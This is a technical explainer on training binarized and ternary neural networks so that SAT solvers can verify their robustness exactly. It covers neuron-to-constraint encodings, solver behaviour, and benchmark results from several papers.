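# Training binarized neural networks so that SAT solvers can verify them quickly

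## Binarized networks and exact verification with SAT

A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights that are all +1 or −1 and activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, that are single bits. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to train such networks in order to save memory and power, since each weight takes one bit and simple bit operations replace most of the arithmetic. A network built from bits also computes a Boolean function, so one can write it exactly as a Boolean formula and use a SAT solver to answer questions about it. A SAT solver is a program that finds values making a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. It can prove, for example, that no small change to a given image will make the network misclassify it, which no amount of testing can establish.

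The SAT formula for an ordinarily trained BNN of useful size is often too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Researchers have therefore changed how they train and build these networks to make the formula easier to solve while losing as little accuracy as possible.

### The binarized block

A BNN is a stack of blocks. Each block takes a list of values, all +1 or −1, and turns it into another such list. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, describe the block as three operations. For one neuron with inputs s₁ to sₙ they are:

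- a linear map, y = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ + c, where every weight wᵢ is +1 or −1 and the bias c is a real number;
- batch normalization, z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y over training data, and α and γ are learned;
- the sign function, which outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

The last block leaves out the sign function. It produces one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

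Some binarized networks use 0 and 1 for the activations instead of −1 and +1. Jia and Rinard chose this form in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) because 0 and 1 correspond directly to false and true. This form also makes it easy to pad the border of an image with zeros, as convolutional layers do. The two forms can represent the same functions.

### Training through the sign function

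Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how the error would change with each weight, then moving the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The sign function prevents this because small changes to its input almost never change its output. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and any gradient passed back through it becomes zero too.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The program applies the real sign function on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function on the backward pass, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The name comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, who credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it "clearly a biased estimator". The estimate has the right sign for a single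 layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed through several layers.

Courbariaux and colleagues added a cut-off to the gradient. If r is the input of the sign function, the gradient passes through when |r| ≤ 1 and becomes zero otherwise. This is the same as using the slope of a function that rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat outside that range. Performance was significantly worse without the cut-off.

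Gradient steps are too small and noisy for a single bit to record, so the training program keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and adds the updates to this copy. The forward pass uses only the copy's sign, so the binary weight flips when many small updates push the copy across zero. The finished network needs only the signs, but one method for solver-friendly training uses the size of the copies to decide which weights to drop.

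The method works well in practice. Courbariaux and colleagues reported test errors of 0.96% and 1.40% from two implementations on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A real-valued network of the time had an error of 0.94%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs in ten classes, the errors were 10.15% and 11.40%, and the real-valued networks in the comparison ranged from 7.62% to 11.68%.

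The straight-through estimator remains a heuristic, and its name covers more than one rule. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude identity rule from an estimator of the same name that is derived for neurons that fire at random. The choice of estimator can affect accuracy considerably. In experiments with stochastic physical neurons in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below roughly 93% with the identity rule in the hidden layer, but was more than 98% with another estimator in the hidden layer and a straight-through rule in the output layer.

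### Exact verification, robustness and three kinds of accuracy

Verifying a network means checking whether it has a stated property on every input in some region. Given enough time, exact verification always ends in a proof of the property or a real counterexample. Incomplete verification, which Jia and Rinard call certification, can prove the property but does not guarantee a real counterexample when the property fails. It typically replaces the network with a simpler mathematical object that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If this approximation has the property, so does the network. If it lacks the property, the violation may occur only in the approximation, so the result is inconclusive. Certification does, however, scale to larger networks.

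Even exact verifiers can be wrong about real-valued networks, because they assume exact arithmetic while the running network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard cite earlier work that exploited this difference to construct adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause a wrong answer, for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust. A BNN avoids the problem once its arithmetic has been reduced to counting, as the derivation below shows.

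Most of this research verifies robustness. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines it for a network F, an input x with true label ℓ, and a bound ε on how much an attacker may change each input value. F is robust within ε at x if F(x + τ) = ℓ for every perturbation τ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. Because the definition applies to one input at a time, a verifier checks each image separately, and researchers then report the results as shares of a test set.

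Papers commonly report three such shares. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the error, bringing it back within ε of the original if it goes too far. Verifiable accuracy is the share for which the network is correct and the verifier has proved it robust within ε.

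PGD accuracy can only overestimate robustness, because an attack can fail even when a harmful change exists. In a BNN the attack also relies on a substitute gradient for the sign function, which may point in the wrong direction. The overestimate can be large. Jia and Rinard trained a BNN with four convolutional layers on MNIST and verified it at ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Natural accuracy was 96.36%, PGD accuracy 87.90% and verifiable accuracy 77.59%. The verifier finished every case within its time limit, so the attack missed an existing harmful change on about one test image in ten.

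### From a neuron to a constraint

The translation into logic starts with a single neuron. Its output is +1 exactly when

α(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ + c − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

Suppose first that α is positive (σ always is). Moving the constants to the right gives

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ R, where R = μ − c − γσ/α.

Next, replace each ±1 value sᵢ with a Boolean variable xᵢ that is 1 for true and 0 for false, using sᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1. After collecting the constants and dividing by two, the condition becomes

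w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ (R + w₁ + … + wₙ)/2.

Some terms on the left still have a minus sign. Since a variable and its negation always add up to 1, −xᵢ equals (not-xᵢ) − 1. Making this replacement for each of the N negative weights, and moving the resulting −N to the other side, leaves a plain sum of literals, a literal being a variable or its negation:

l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ (R + w₁ + … + wₙ)/2 + N.

The left side counts the true literals. This count is a whole number, so we can round the right side up without changing whether the inequality holds. The rounded value is the neuron's threshold, b. The neuron is therefore a reified cardinality constraint, meaning that its Boolean output is true exactly when at least b of its n literals are true.

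If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so "at least" becomes "at most" and the right side rounds down. If α is zero, the sign of γ alone determines the output. A weight of zero, which sparse networks allow, removes its literal from the list.

Narodytska and colleagues illustrate the translation with a neuron that has three inputs, x₀, x₁ and x₂, and weights 1, −1 and 1. Its bias is 0, and its batch normalization has α = 0.1, μ = 1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.1. Here R = 1 − 0 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. The weights add up to 1, which gives

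x₀ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2.

One weight is negative, so N = 1, and

x₀ + not-x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2.

A count of at least 3/2 is a count of at least 2. The neuron is true when at least 2 of x₀, not-x₁ and x₂ are true. A spot check agrees: with x₀ true and the other two false, two of the three literals hold, and the original arithmetic gives 0.1 × (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) + 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive. (The general formula printed in the 2020 paper subtracts N where it should add it; the derivation in the 2018 paper has the correct sign.)

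SAT solvers normally read formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. Six clauses are enough for this small neuron, two for each pair of its three literals. One makes the output true if both literals are true, and the other makes it false if both are false. Neurons with hundreds of inputs need extra variables and far more clauses, unless the solver can read the constraint directly. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a solver in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Their sample input contains the small neuron's constraint as a single line listing the three literals, the threshold 2 and the output variable.

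The real-valued constants of batch normalization affect the output only through b, a whole number, so a network that runs by counting and comparing has no rounding errors that the verifier could miss. When all weights are +1 or −1, the threshold simplifies to (n + R)/2, rounded up. This is about half the number of inputs unless training pushes R far from zero.

Training sometimes makes a neuron constant. The second neuron in the same example has weights −1, −1 and 1, with μ = −1 and γ = 0.2, so R = −3 and b = 0. Its constraint, "at least 0 of 3", holds for every input, so its output never changes.

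### The query and its two answers

The constraints of all the neurons, taken together, describe the whole network. They share variables: the output of a neuron in one block is an input to neurons in the next. In the output block, the statement that one class scores higher than another becomes one more cardinality constraint over the last hidden activations. Narodytska and colleagues then combine three parts into a single formula:

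allowed inputs AND network AND NOT property.

For robustness, the first part constrains each pixel to lie within ε of its original value and within the valid range for an image. The last part requires the network to misclassify the image, meaning that at least one other class scores higher than the true one.

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns values for all the variables, and the values of the input variables describe an altered image that the network misclassifies. Running the network on that image can confirm the result. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such image exists and the network is robust within ε at that input. Because the translation is exact, neither answer depends on an approximation. Brute force could not replace the solver because a BNN with 1,000 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input configurations (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017, *Verification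 of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*).

An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no image to check, so users have to trust the solver's code. Yang and colleagues therefore made their solver write a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. The solver finished all 125 unsatisfiable robustness queries, and the checker confirmed 124. The work also exposed a bug that conventional testing was unlikely to catch, in which the solver drew wrong inferences from neuron constraints. MiniSatCS, the solver that Jia and Rinard built for their system EEV, uses an exact method but produces no such proofs, because the standard proof format cannot express its steps. Its results therefore depend on the program being correct.

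### The first encodings

In 2017, two groups independently developed exact translations of BNNs into SAT. Narodytska and colleagues used cardinality constraints. Cheng and colleagues treated the network as a hardware circuit in which each neuron compares its inputs with its weights bit by bit, counts the matches and checks whether they make up at least half the total. They used existing circuit tools to turn this circuit into a formula, and let neurons in the same layer share parts of their counts where their weights agree.

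Both methods handled only small networks. The BNN in the 2018 paper had four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons and classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly. Courbariaux and colleagues, who introduced BNNs, had used three hidden layers of 2,048 or 4,096 neurons each for MNIST. Even for the smaller 2018 network, the formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

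With 300 seconds per image, a standard SAT solver determined whether the network was robust on 180 of 200 MNIST images at ε = 1 (one grey level) and 191 at ε = 5. On a variant with photographs behind the digits, the count fell from 191 at ε = 1 to 104 at ε = 5. Only 3 of those 104 results were proofs of robustness; for the other 101, the solver found a counterexample.

Cheng and colleagues tested wider networks on a different question, whether any input at all could make the network give high scores to two classes at once, such as a stop sign and a priority road sign. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons, most queries took a little over two minutes. With three layers of 500, proving that no such input existed took 31 minutes, and one query was still unsolved after 90. With three layers of 1,000, the basic method ran out of memory on a machine with 250 GB. Sharing the counts brought those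 queries down to under ten minutes, but in all of them such an input existed, so the solver never had to prove that there was none.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues still described existing SAT-based methods as limited to toy networks with a few layers and hundreds of neurons, although in the same paper they credited MiniSatCS with reaching thousands.

### Why the particular network matters

There is a general reason to expect difficulty. Verifying a BNN is NP-complete: a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as solving an arbitrary Boolean formula. Cheng and colleagues proved this in 2017, and Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, set out another proof that is easy to follow. They show that binarized neurons can act as logic gates, with +1 for true and −1 for false:

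- A neuron with a single weight of −1 computes NOT.
- A neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 computes OR, because the sum is negative only when all three inputs are −1.
- A neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1) computes AND, because the sum is positive only when all m inputs are +1.

With these gates, one can turn any CNF formula into a BNN of similar size that outputs +1 exactly when the formula is true. A method that verified every BNN quickly would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP. Restricting the method to shallow networks does not help, because the 2017 proof needs only one layer, with one neuron for each clause and three variables plus constant terms feeding each neuron.

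The result concerns the worst case, and some questions about BNNs are much easier. Goyal and Dutta compare two ways of covering a rectangle of an image. If each covered pixel can take its own value, deciding whether some choice of values makes the network misclassify the image is again NP-complete. If all covered pixels must share one value, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each neuron in the first layer switches at most once as that value varies, so testing one value from each interval between the switching points covers every case. Robustness within ε is the harder kind of problem because each pixel can change independently.

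No solver, then, can be fast on every BNN, so fast verification depends on favorable properties of the particular network. Training sets the weights and batch normalization constants, which determine each constraint's literals and threshold. Many networks classify a test set about equally well, but some have formulas that are far easier to solve. Steering training toward these networks requires control over the training process, which Narodytska and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. It excludes anyone who has to verify a finished network supplied by someone else. Narodytska and colleagues expect designers to accept changes to training as long as accuracy does not suffer.

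## What makes a binarized network slow to verify

Training can speed up verification only by removing what makes the formula hard for the solver. Nearly all modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which handles the formula of an ordinary BNN poorly because the formula is very large, its constraints rarely force any values, and few variables connect one layer to the next. Solvers that handle neuron constraints directly avoid most of the extra size, but the other two difficulties come from the network itself.

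### How a SAT solver searches

CDCL repeats three steps:

- Branching: the solver picks a variable that has no value yet and tries one. A heuristic chooses the variable.
- Propagation: if every literal in a clause except one is false, the last one must be true. The solver sets it, which may force further values in other clauses.
- Clause learning: if every literal in a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict. It works out which branching choices caused the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to try something else.

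The search ends when the solver has assigned every variable a value without a conflict, which gives a solution, or when it reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any of its choices, which proves that no solution exists.

Yang and colleagues give a small example with four variables and five constraints:

- x₁ or not-x₂
- not-x₁ or x₃
- not-x₄
- an odd number of x₁, not-x₂ and not-x₃ are true
- x₄ is true exactly when at least 2 of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true.

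The last constraint is a binarized neuron with output x₄. Since x₄ must be false, at most one of the neuron's three literals can be true. The solver branches by trying x₃ = true. The other two literals must then be false, so x₁ is false and x₂ is true, which violates the first constraint. The solver learns that x₃ must be false. Propagation then gives x₁ = false from the second constraint and x₂ = false from the first. Exactly two literals in the fourth constraint are now true, which violates it because two is even. This conflict doesn't depend on any branching choice, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

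The solver needed only one guess, although four variables have 16 combinations of values. CDCL is fast when a few choices force many other values and conflicts come early. The learned clauses are then short, and a short clause rules out a large part of the search space.

### The size of the formula

To translate each neuron's count into clauses, Narodytska and colleagues used an encoding called the sequential counter. For a neuron with literals l₁ to lₙ and threshold b, it adds a variable r(i, j) that is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. Each of these variables depends on earlier ones:

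r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1)).

In words, at least j of the first i literals are true if at least j of the first i − 1 are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and the ith literal is also true. The last variable, r(n, b), is the neuron's output. Since i runs up to n and j up to b, the encoding needs about n·b extra variables, and each definition takes up to four clauses.

A neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network can have 784 inputs, one for each pixel. If all its weights are +1 or −1, its threshold is typically near half the number of inputs, 392. The counter then has 784 × 392 = 307,328 variables and about 1.2 million clauses. A sparse neuron with 50 inputs and a threshold of 5 needs only 50 × 5 = 250 variables and about 1,000 clauses. It has about a sixteenth as many inputs, but its encoding is more than 1,200 times smaller because its threshold is also lower.

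The extra variables add up quickly over a layer. The fully connected network that Narodytska and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. Each neuron in the second hidden layer has 500 inputs, so with thresholds near 250, that layer alone would need 300 × 500 × 250 = 37.5 million extra variables. The encoding of the first layer is often smaller than n·b suggests, because many pixels cannot change their binary value within ε and become constants. The encodings of later layers cannot be reduced as easily. With limits of 10 GB of memory for the encoding program and 100 seconds per query for the solver, Narodytska and colleagues could not solve any query for the ordinarily trained version of this network, mostly because memory ran out.

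More compact encodings exist, such as cardinality networks, which are based on sorting circuits and need on the order of n·(log b)² variables and clauses. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, this is about 58,000 for the dense neuron instead of 307,000. For the sparse neuron it is about 270, which is no improvement on 250. Jia and Rinard tried both encodings with the same solver on two MNIST networks they had trained to have low thresholds. Cardinality networks reduced the mean solving time from 0.060 to 0.034 seconds on the smaller network but raised it from 0.242 to 0.388 seconds on the larger one.

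Size does not explain all of the difficulty. Narodytska and colleagues also gave their queries to CPLEX, an integer programming solver that works with linear inequalities instead of clauses. CPLEX also failed on most queries for the networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Constraints that force nothing

Propagation does much of the work in a SAT solver, and a BNN formula gives it little to work with. Narodytska and colleagues explain this with a constraint on three literals:

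not-x₀ + not-x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

Suppose the solver has set x₀ to true. One of the three literals is now false, so the other two must be true. The solver can set x₁ to false and x₂ to true without guessing.

In a BNN, however, the constraint is reified and has an output variable y. While y is unassigned, setting x₀ to true forces nothing, because the remaining inputs can take any values and y becomes true or false to match. Because every hidden neuron has such a constraint, the solver often has to make many choices before it reaches a conflict, and by then the conflict may depend on many of them.

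The problem grows with the size of the neuron. For the dense neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, the solver can infer the output only once 392 literals are true or 393 are false. If true and false values are about equally common, it must fix nearly all the inputs first. The sparse neuron with 50 inputs and a threshold of 5 becomes true as soon as five literals are true, so the solver would need to fix about ten inputs on average.

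The solver can also infer little about the dense neuron's inputs from its output. Even if it knows the output is true, it cannot infer any input until 392 of the literals are false.

### Little shared work and loosely linked layers

All the neurons in a fully connected layer count over the same inputs, so one might expect them to share much of the work. Narodytska and colleagues give an example of two neurons with the constraints

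x₀ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and −x₀ − x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2.

Both contain the partial sum −x₁ + x₂, which the formula could encode once and use twice. How often such sharing is possible depends on where the weights agree, and ordinary training imposes no pattern on their signs. If the signs were coin flips, two neurons would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the same weights on their first ten inputs. Cheng and colleagues made larger networks solvable by sharing counts, but Narodytska and colleagues judge the amount of sharing in a standard BNN to be rather small.

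Neighboring layers also share few variables in the formula, only the activations passed between them. In the example above, 500 activations enter the second hidden layer and 300 leave it, while its counters contain as many as 37.5 million variables.

The network's constraints can never contradict one another, since every input produces some output. Contradictions arise only from the conditions that the query places on the input image and the predicted class. Narodytska and colleagues therefore suggest that a solver start at the first or last layer and work through the network in order. A general branching heuristic may instead jump between layers and set activations in the middle that turn out much later to be impossible for any allowed image.

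They also see an opportunity for a solver to split the formula at the boundaries between layers. Some earlier methods had used this idea in limited forms, and one had searched from the last layer to the first, but as of 2020 no solver had been designed around it.

Deeper networks may be harder to verify. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) estimated how many inputs of a BNN violate a property, and 27 of the 31 queries that timed out came from the only architecture with three hidden layers. That architecture also had the most neurons, so the timeouts could be due to its depth, its size or both.

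### Reading the neuron constraints directly

A solver does not need the counter variables if it does the counting directly. Jia and Rinard built MiniSatCS to do this by extending MiniSat 2.2, a small, well-optimized CDCL solver. CDCL can handle constraints that are not clauses, as long as the solver can infer new values from known ones and explain each inference when a conflict occurs.

For a neuron with n literals, threshold b and output y, the solver uses two kinds of inference. *Target-inferring* finds the output from the inputs:

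- if b literals are true, y is true;
- if n − b + 1 literals are false, y is false.

*Operand-inferring* finds inputs when the output is already known:

- if y is true and n − b literals are false, all the remaining literals are true;
- if y is false and b − 1 literals are true, all the remaining literals are false.

MiniSatCS stores constraints internally in an equivalent "at most" form. It keeps running counts of the true and false literals in each constraint and updates them whenever a relevant variable changes, so it does not have to reread the whole list of literals each time. The dense neuron now needs one constraint with 784 literals instead of 307,000 extra variables. Jia and Rinard also switched off a standard MiniSat heuristic that reuses a variable's previous value when branching, because BNN queries ran faster without it.

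These rules make inference faster, but reification still limits what the solver can infer. In the three-literal example, if one literal is false and the output is unknown, the solver can't infer any other value.

Jia and Rinard compared solvers on a network they call MNIST-MLP, which has the same layer sizes as the fully connected network of Narodytska and colleagues. The alternatives were:

- MiniSat with the sequential counter encoding;
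- MiniSat with cardinality networks;
- Z3, a general-purpose solver that translates the sums into sorting circuits;
- RoundingSat, a solver for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over Boolean literals with integer weights.

Each query had a one-hour limit. MiniSatCS was several orders of magnitude faster than all the other solvers. Its times were also shorter than those Narodytska and colleagues had published for their own version of the network, but that comparison is rough because the two groups trained different networks and prepared the images differently.

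The network in this test was already well suited to verification by a solver. Jia and Rinard had trained it with BinMask, their method for learning which weights to keep, and only about 18,000 of its 623,000 weights were nonzero. It still classified 97.14% of test images correctly.

The table shows the mean solving times they reported for several convolutional networks, in seconds over 40 test images, with each timeout counted as about 3,600 seconds. Conv-small has two convolutional layers and conv-large has four, and none of these networks was trained on adversarial examples. "Ternary" means that small weights were set to zero during training, and "CBD" (cardinality bound decay) is a training penalty on high neuron thresholds.

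| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST, BinMask | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 2.249 |
| conv-small, CIFAR-10, ternary | 0.267 | 0.361 | 411.638 | 327.303 |
| conv-large, MNIST, BinMask + CBD | 0.664 | 33.922 | 146.567 | 225.861 |
| conv-large, CIFAR-10, BinMask + CBD | 1.415 | 19.162 | 3,515.386 | 168.079 |

MiniSat is the most informative comparison, because MiniSatCS is the same program with native constraints and a few changed settings. MiniSatCS was more than 100 times faster in every row. But a better solver is not enough by itself. On a conv-large network trained for MNIST with ternary weights and no threshold penalty, MiniSatCS still ran out of time on 68% of the images.

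### The reviewer's objection

Jia and Rinard's original submission to NeurIPS compared MiniSatCS only with sequential counters and Z3. One reviewer objected that pseudo-Boolean and constraint programming solvers could already handle cardinality constraints without extra variables, and that some of these solvers extended MiniSat. The submission did not discuss these solvers or test against them.

A possible reply is that those solvers handle plain constraints, while a neuron needs a reified one. The meta-review of Jia and Rinard records the answer to this: two ordinary inequalities can express a reified constraint. If S is the number of true literals, they are

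S + b·(not-y) ≥ b and (n − b + 1)·y ≥ S − b + 1.

Two inequalities can encode a neuron with output y, threshold b and S true literals. The first makes y false when S is below b, and the second makes y true when S is at least b. For a neuron with three literals and a threshold of 2, they are S + 2·(not-y) ≥ 2 and 2y ≥ S − 1. One reviewer expected the speedup over a solver using such inequalities to be less impressive. Other reviewers replied that it was fair to compare the system with methods that people had actually used on binarized networks.

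Jia and Rinard ran more experiments, and the published paper includes RoundingSat with these two inequalities. The results partly support the reviewer. In the table above, RoundingSat was about 7 to 900 times faster than MiniSat, so an existing solver could have provided much of the improvement. MiniSatCS was still faster than RoundingSat in every test, by a factor of 1.35 to more than 80 in mean time.

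The smallest factor comes from the ternary conv-small network on CIFAR-10, where one image took MiniSatCS 5.7 seconds and accounts for over half of its mean time. The gap was much wider on a typical image, with median times of 0.006 seconds for MiniSatCS and 0.098 seconds for RoundingSat.

The reviewer also asked the authors to remove a claim that MiniSatCS was the first solver to handle reified cardinality constraints natively. The published paper makes the narrower claim that they knew of no earlier use of the two-inequality encoding to analyze BNNs.

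### Shorter reasons and checkable proofs

Yang and colleagues later built CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which adds native neuron constraints to a more modern solver, CryptoMiniSat. It uses the same kinds of inference as MiniSatCS but gives shorter reasons for them.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 5 and its output is false, but eight of its literals are true. Any five of the true literals are enough to explain this conflict. MiniSatCS puts all eight and the output into the conflict clause, which makes nine literals. CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts in only five and the output, which makes six. The shorter clause rules out eight times as many combinations of values, because removing a literal from a clause doubles the number of combinations it rules out.

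On a benchmark of 960 robustness queries, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. Both solved every query, but the slowest took 75 seconds with CryptoMiniSat-BNN and 309 seconds with MiniSatCS. The experiment does not show how much of this gain comes from shorter reasons, because CryptoMiniSat also has more advanced search techniques than MiniSat.

The larger difference is that CryptoMiniSat-BNN can prove its negative answers. During conflict analysis, it records each clause it derived from a neuron, with the neuron's number. A separate checker then tests whether the clause follows from that neuron. In the four-variable example, one recorded clause is "not-x₁ or not-x₃". The checker assumes the opposite, that x₁ and x₃ are both true. Two of the neuron's literals are then true, so x₄ would have to be true as well. But x₄ is false, so the clause must hold. The checker is formally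 verified down to its machine code.

No adversarial input exists for 125 of the 960 queries. Yang and colleagues ran three solvers on these, allowing 500 seconds per query, and used a checker to examine each proof. CaDiCaL, a leading CNF solver, used the clause encoding, while RoundingSat used pseudo-Boolean constraints.

| Solver | Queries solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
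| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 26 times faster than CaDiCaL and 3 times faster than RoundingSat, counting only the queries that both solvers in each comparison finished. RoundingSat solved nearly all the queries, but its checker ran out of time on many of the proofs.

Extra variables are an even greater burden when the task is to estimate how many adversarial inputs exist. The certificate for such a count must list solutions with a value for every variable, including those the encoding added. Yang and colleagues obtained fully certified counts for 41 of the 960 queries with the CNF encoding and for 827 with native constraints.

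Proof checking also uncovered the bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN mentioned earlier. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites "fewer than b literals are true" as "at least n − b + 1 of their negations are true", so that every constraint has the same form. The solver negated the literals but did not make the same change in the lists it used to update its counts, so the counts and the inferences based on them could be wrong.

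The benchmark networks were small, and nobody had trained them to be easy for solvers. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* introduced them, using four fully connected architectures with 70 to 400 hidden neurons. The inputs were MNIST images reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. Half of the queries are about networks trained in the ordinary way, and half are about networks trained with adversarial examples. Every weight is +1 or −1, never zero, so the neurons are dense, but none has more than 200 inputs.

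The queries also cover few inputs. In 600 of them, the attacker may flip at most two of the 100 pixels, which allows only 5,051 images. In the largest, the attacker flips exactly five pixels, which allows about 75 million. A program could check every image in most of these queries by running the network on it. Checking every image is not possible for the robustness queries on larger grey or color images, where the attacker can change every pixel. Yang and colleagues did not test their solver on the sparse convolutional networks for which Jia and Rinard designed MiniSatCS, so their solver's twofold advantage may not hold on those networks.

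## Ternary weights

A neuron with hundreds of inputs needs a large encoding and gives the solver few chances to infer anything. A weight of zero removes an input from the neuron's count, so Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with ternary weights (−1, 0 or +1). This requires one small change to ordinary BNN training. A SAT solver could then verify networks when it had run out of memory or time on their dense versions.

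### The ternary rule

Training still updates a real-valued copy w of every weight, but instead of just the sign of w, the forward pass now uses

a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and a = 0 otherwise,

where T is the weight cut-off. Suppose the copies of a neuron's three weights are 0.41, −0.02 and 0.01. Ordinary binarization turns them into 1, −1 and 1. With T = 0.03, the ternary rule turns them into 1, 0 and 0.

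A weight that has become zero can become nonzero again. The neuron computes y = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + c, so the derivative of y with respect to a₂ is s₂, whatever the value of a₂. The straight-through estimator passes this gradient to the copy of a₂, which keeps changing while a₂ is zero. If the copy drifts from −0.02 to −0.035, a₂ becomes −1 again.

Ternary weights were first used to save memory and energy. In *Trained Ternary Quantization*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2016) used them to shrink image classifiers about 16-fold. Their method improves accuracy by learning two scaling factors for each layer, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. This would suit a SAT solver less well, because inputs with positive and negative weights would count by different amounts, and the neuron would no longer simply count true literals. Narodytska and colleagues keep the weights at exactly −1,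 0 and +1.

### Choosing the cut-off

Narodytska and colleagues first trained an ordinary BNN, looked at how the absolute values of its real-valued copies were distributed, and picked T from that distribution. They then trained a ternary network with T fixed. They used T = 0.04 for MNIST and T = 0.03 for their other two datasets. These values lay between the 60% and 80% quantiles, depending on the dataset and on how accurate the resulting network was. (The slides of a talk on the work, Narodytska, in *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, give the 40% and 60% percentiles with T = 0.03.)

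In principle the program could learn T as well. Narodytska and colleagues kept it fixed because the real-valued copies tend to gather around −1, 0 and 1 during training, so a fixed cut-off can separate the group around zero from the other two. They attribute this observation to *Regularized Binary Network Training* (Darabi, Belbahri and colleagues, 2018). The method in that paper includes a penalty that pushes weights toward the binary values, so the grouping may be weaker in networks trained without the penalty.

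Whether a given T is high or low depends on how large the copies are. *Compressing Low Precision Deep Neural Networks Using Sparsity-Induced Regularization in Ternary Networks* (Faraone, Fraser and colleagues, 2017) sets the cut-off as high as 0.9. Jia and Rinard, who started training from weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, used 0.005 in one comparison. Other rules calculate the cut-off from the weights, so it changes as the weights grow or shrink. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.05 times the largest absolute value in each layer, and an earlier method they describe uses 0.7 times the average absolute value.

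### Removing weights during training or afterwards

Training a dense BNN and then deleting the weights with the smallest copies would be simpler, but heavy deletion is likely to damage the network unless it is trained again. The remaining weights and the batch normalization constants were fitted to sums that included the deleted terms.

The lottery ticket method of Frankle and Carbin (2019) alternates between training a network and pruning it, which means removing some of its weights. Narodytska and colleagues consider their own method similar, but they apply the cut-off on every forward pass, so training and pruning happen together. The other weights and the batch normalization constants adjust as weights become zero. Jia and Rinard add that repeated pruning and retraining takes especially long when each round includes adversarial training, which is already slow.

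Faraone and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a ternary network, permanently removed weights whose copies lay below a second cut-off, and retrained the rest. On MNIST, with both cut-offs at 0.9, they removed 80% of the weights, all of them already zero, and the test error was 0.92%. Raising the second cut-off to 0.95 removed 91%, including some nonzero weights, and the error rose to 1.08%.

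### How a neuron's constraint shrinks

The three-input neuron from the first section shows the effect on the formula. Its weights were 1, −1 and 1, and its constraint was "at least 2 of x₀, not-x₁ and x₂". Narodytska and colleagues suppose that ternary quantization changes the weights to 1, 0 and 0. With the same batch normalization constants, R is still 0 and the condition becomes

x₀ ≥ 1/2.

Since x₀ is 0 or 1, this means x₀ is true. The output now equals x₀. Six clauses become two, and the solver can infer either value from the other alone.

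Zhu and colleagues found such neurons in real networks. Some convolutional filters (small sets of weights that a network applies at every position in an image) had a single nonzero weight, and others had none.

For larger neurons, zeros reduce the threshold along with the number of literals. If n now counts only the nonzero weights and N of them are negative, the weights add up to n − 2N. The threshold from the earlier derivation becomes

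(R + n − 2N)/2 + N = (n + R)/2,

rounded up. This is the same expression as for a dense neuron, but with a smaller n. If R is close to zero, the threshold is about half the number of remaining inputs. The sequential counter needs about n·b variables, so removing nine-tenths of a neuron's inputs makes its counter about 100 times smaller.

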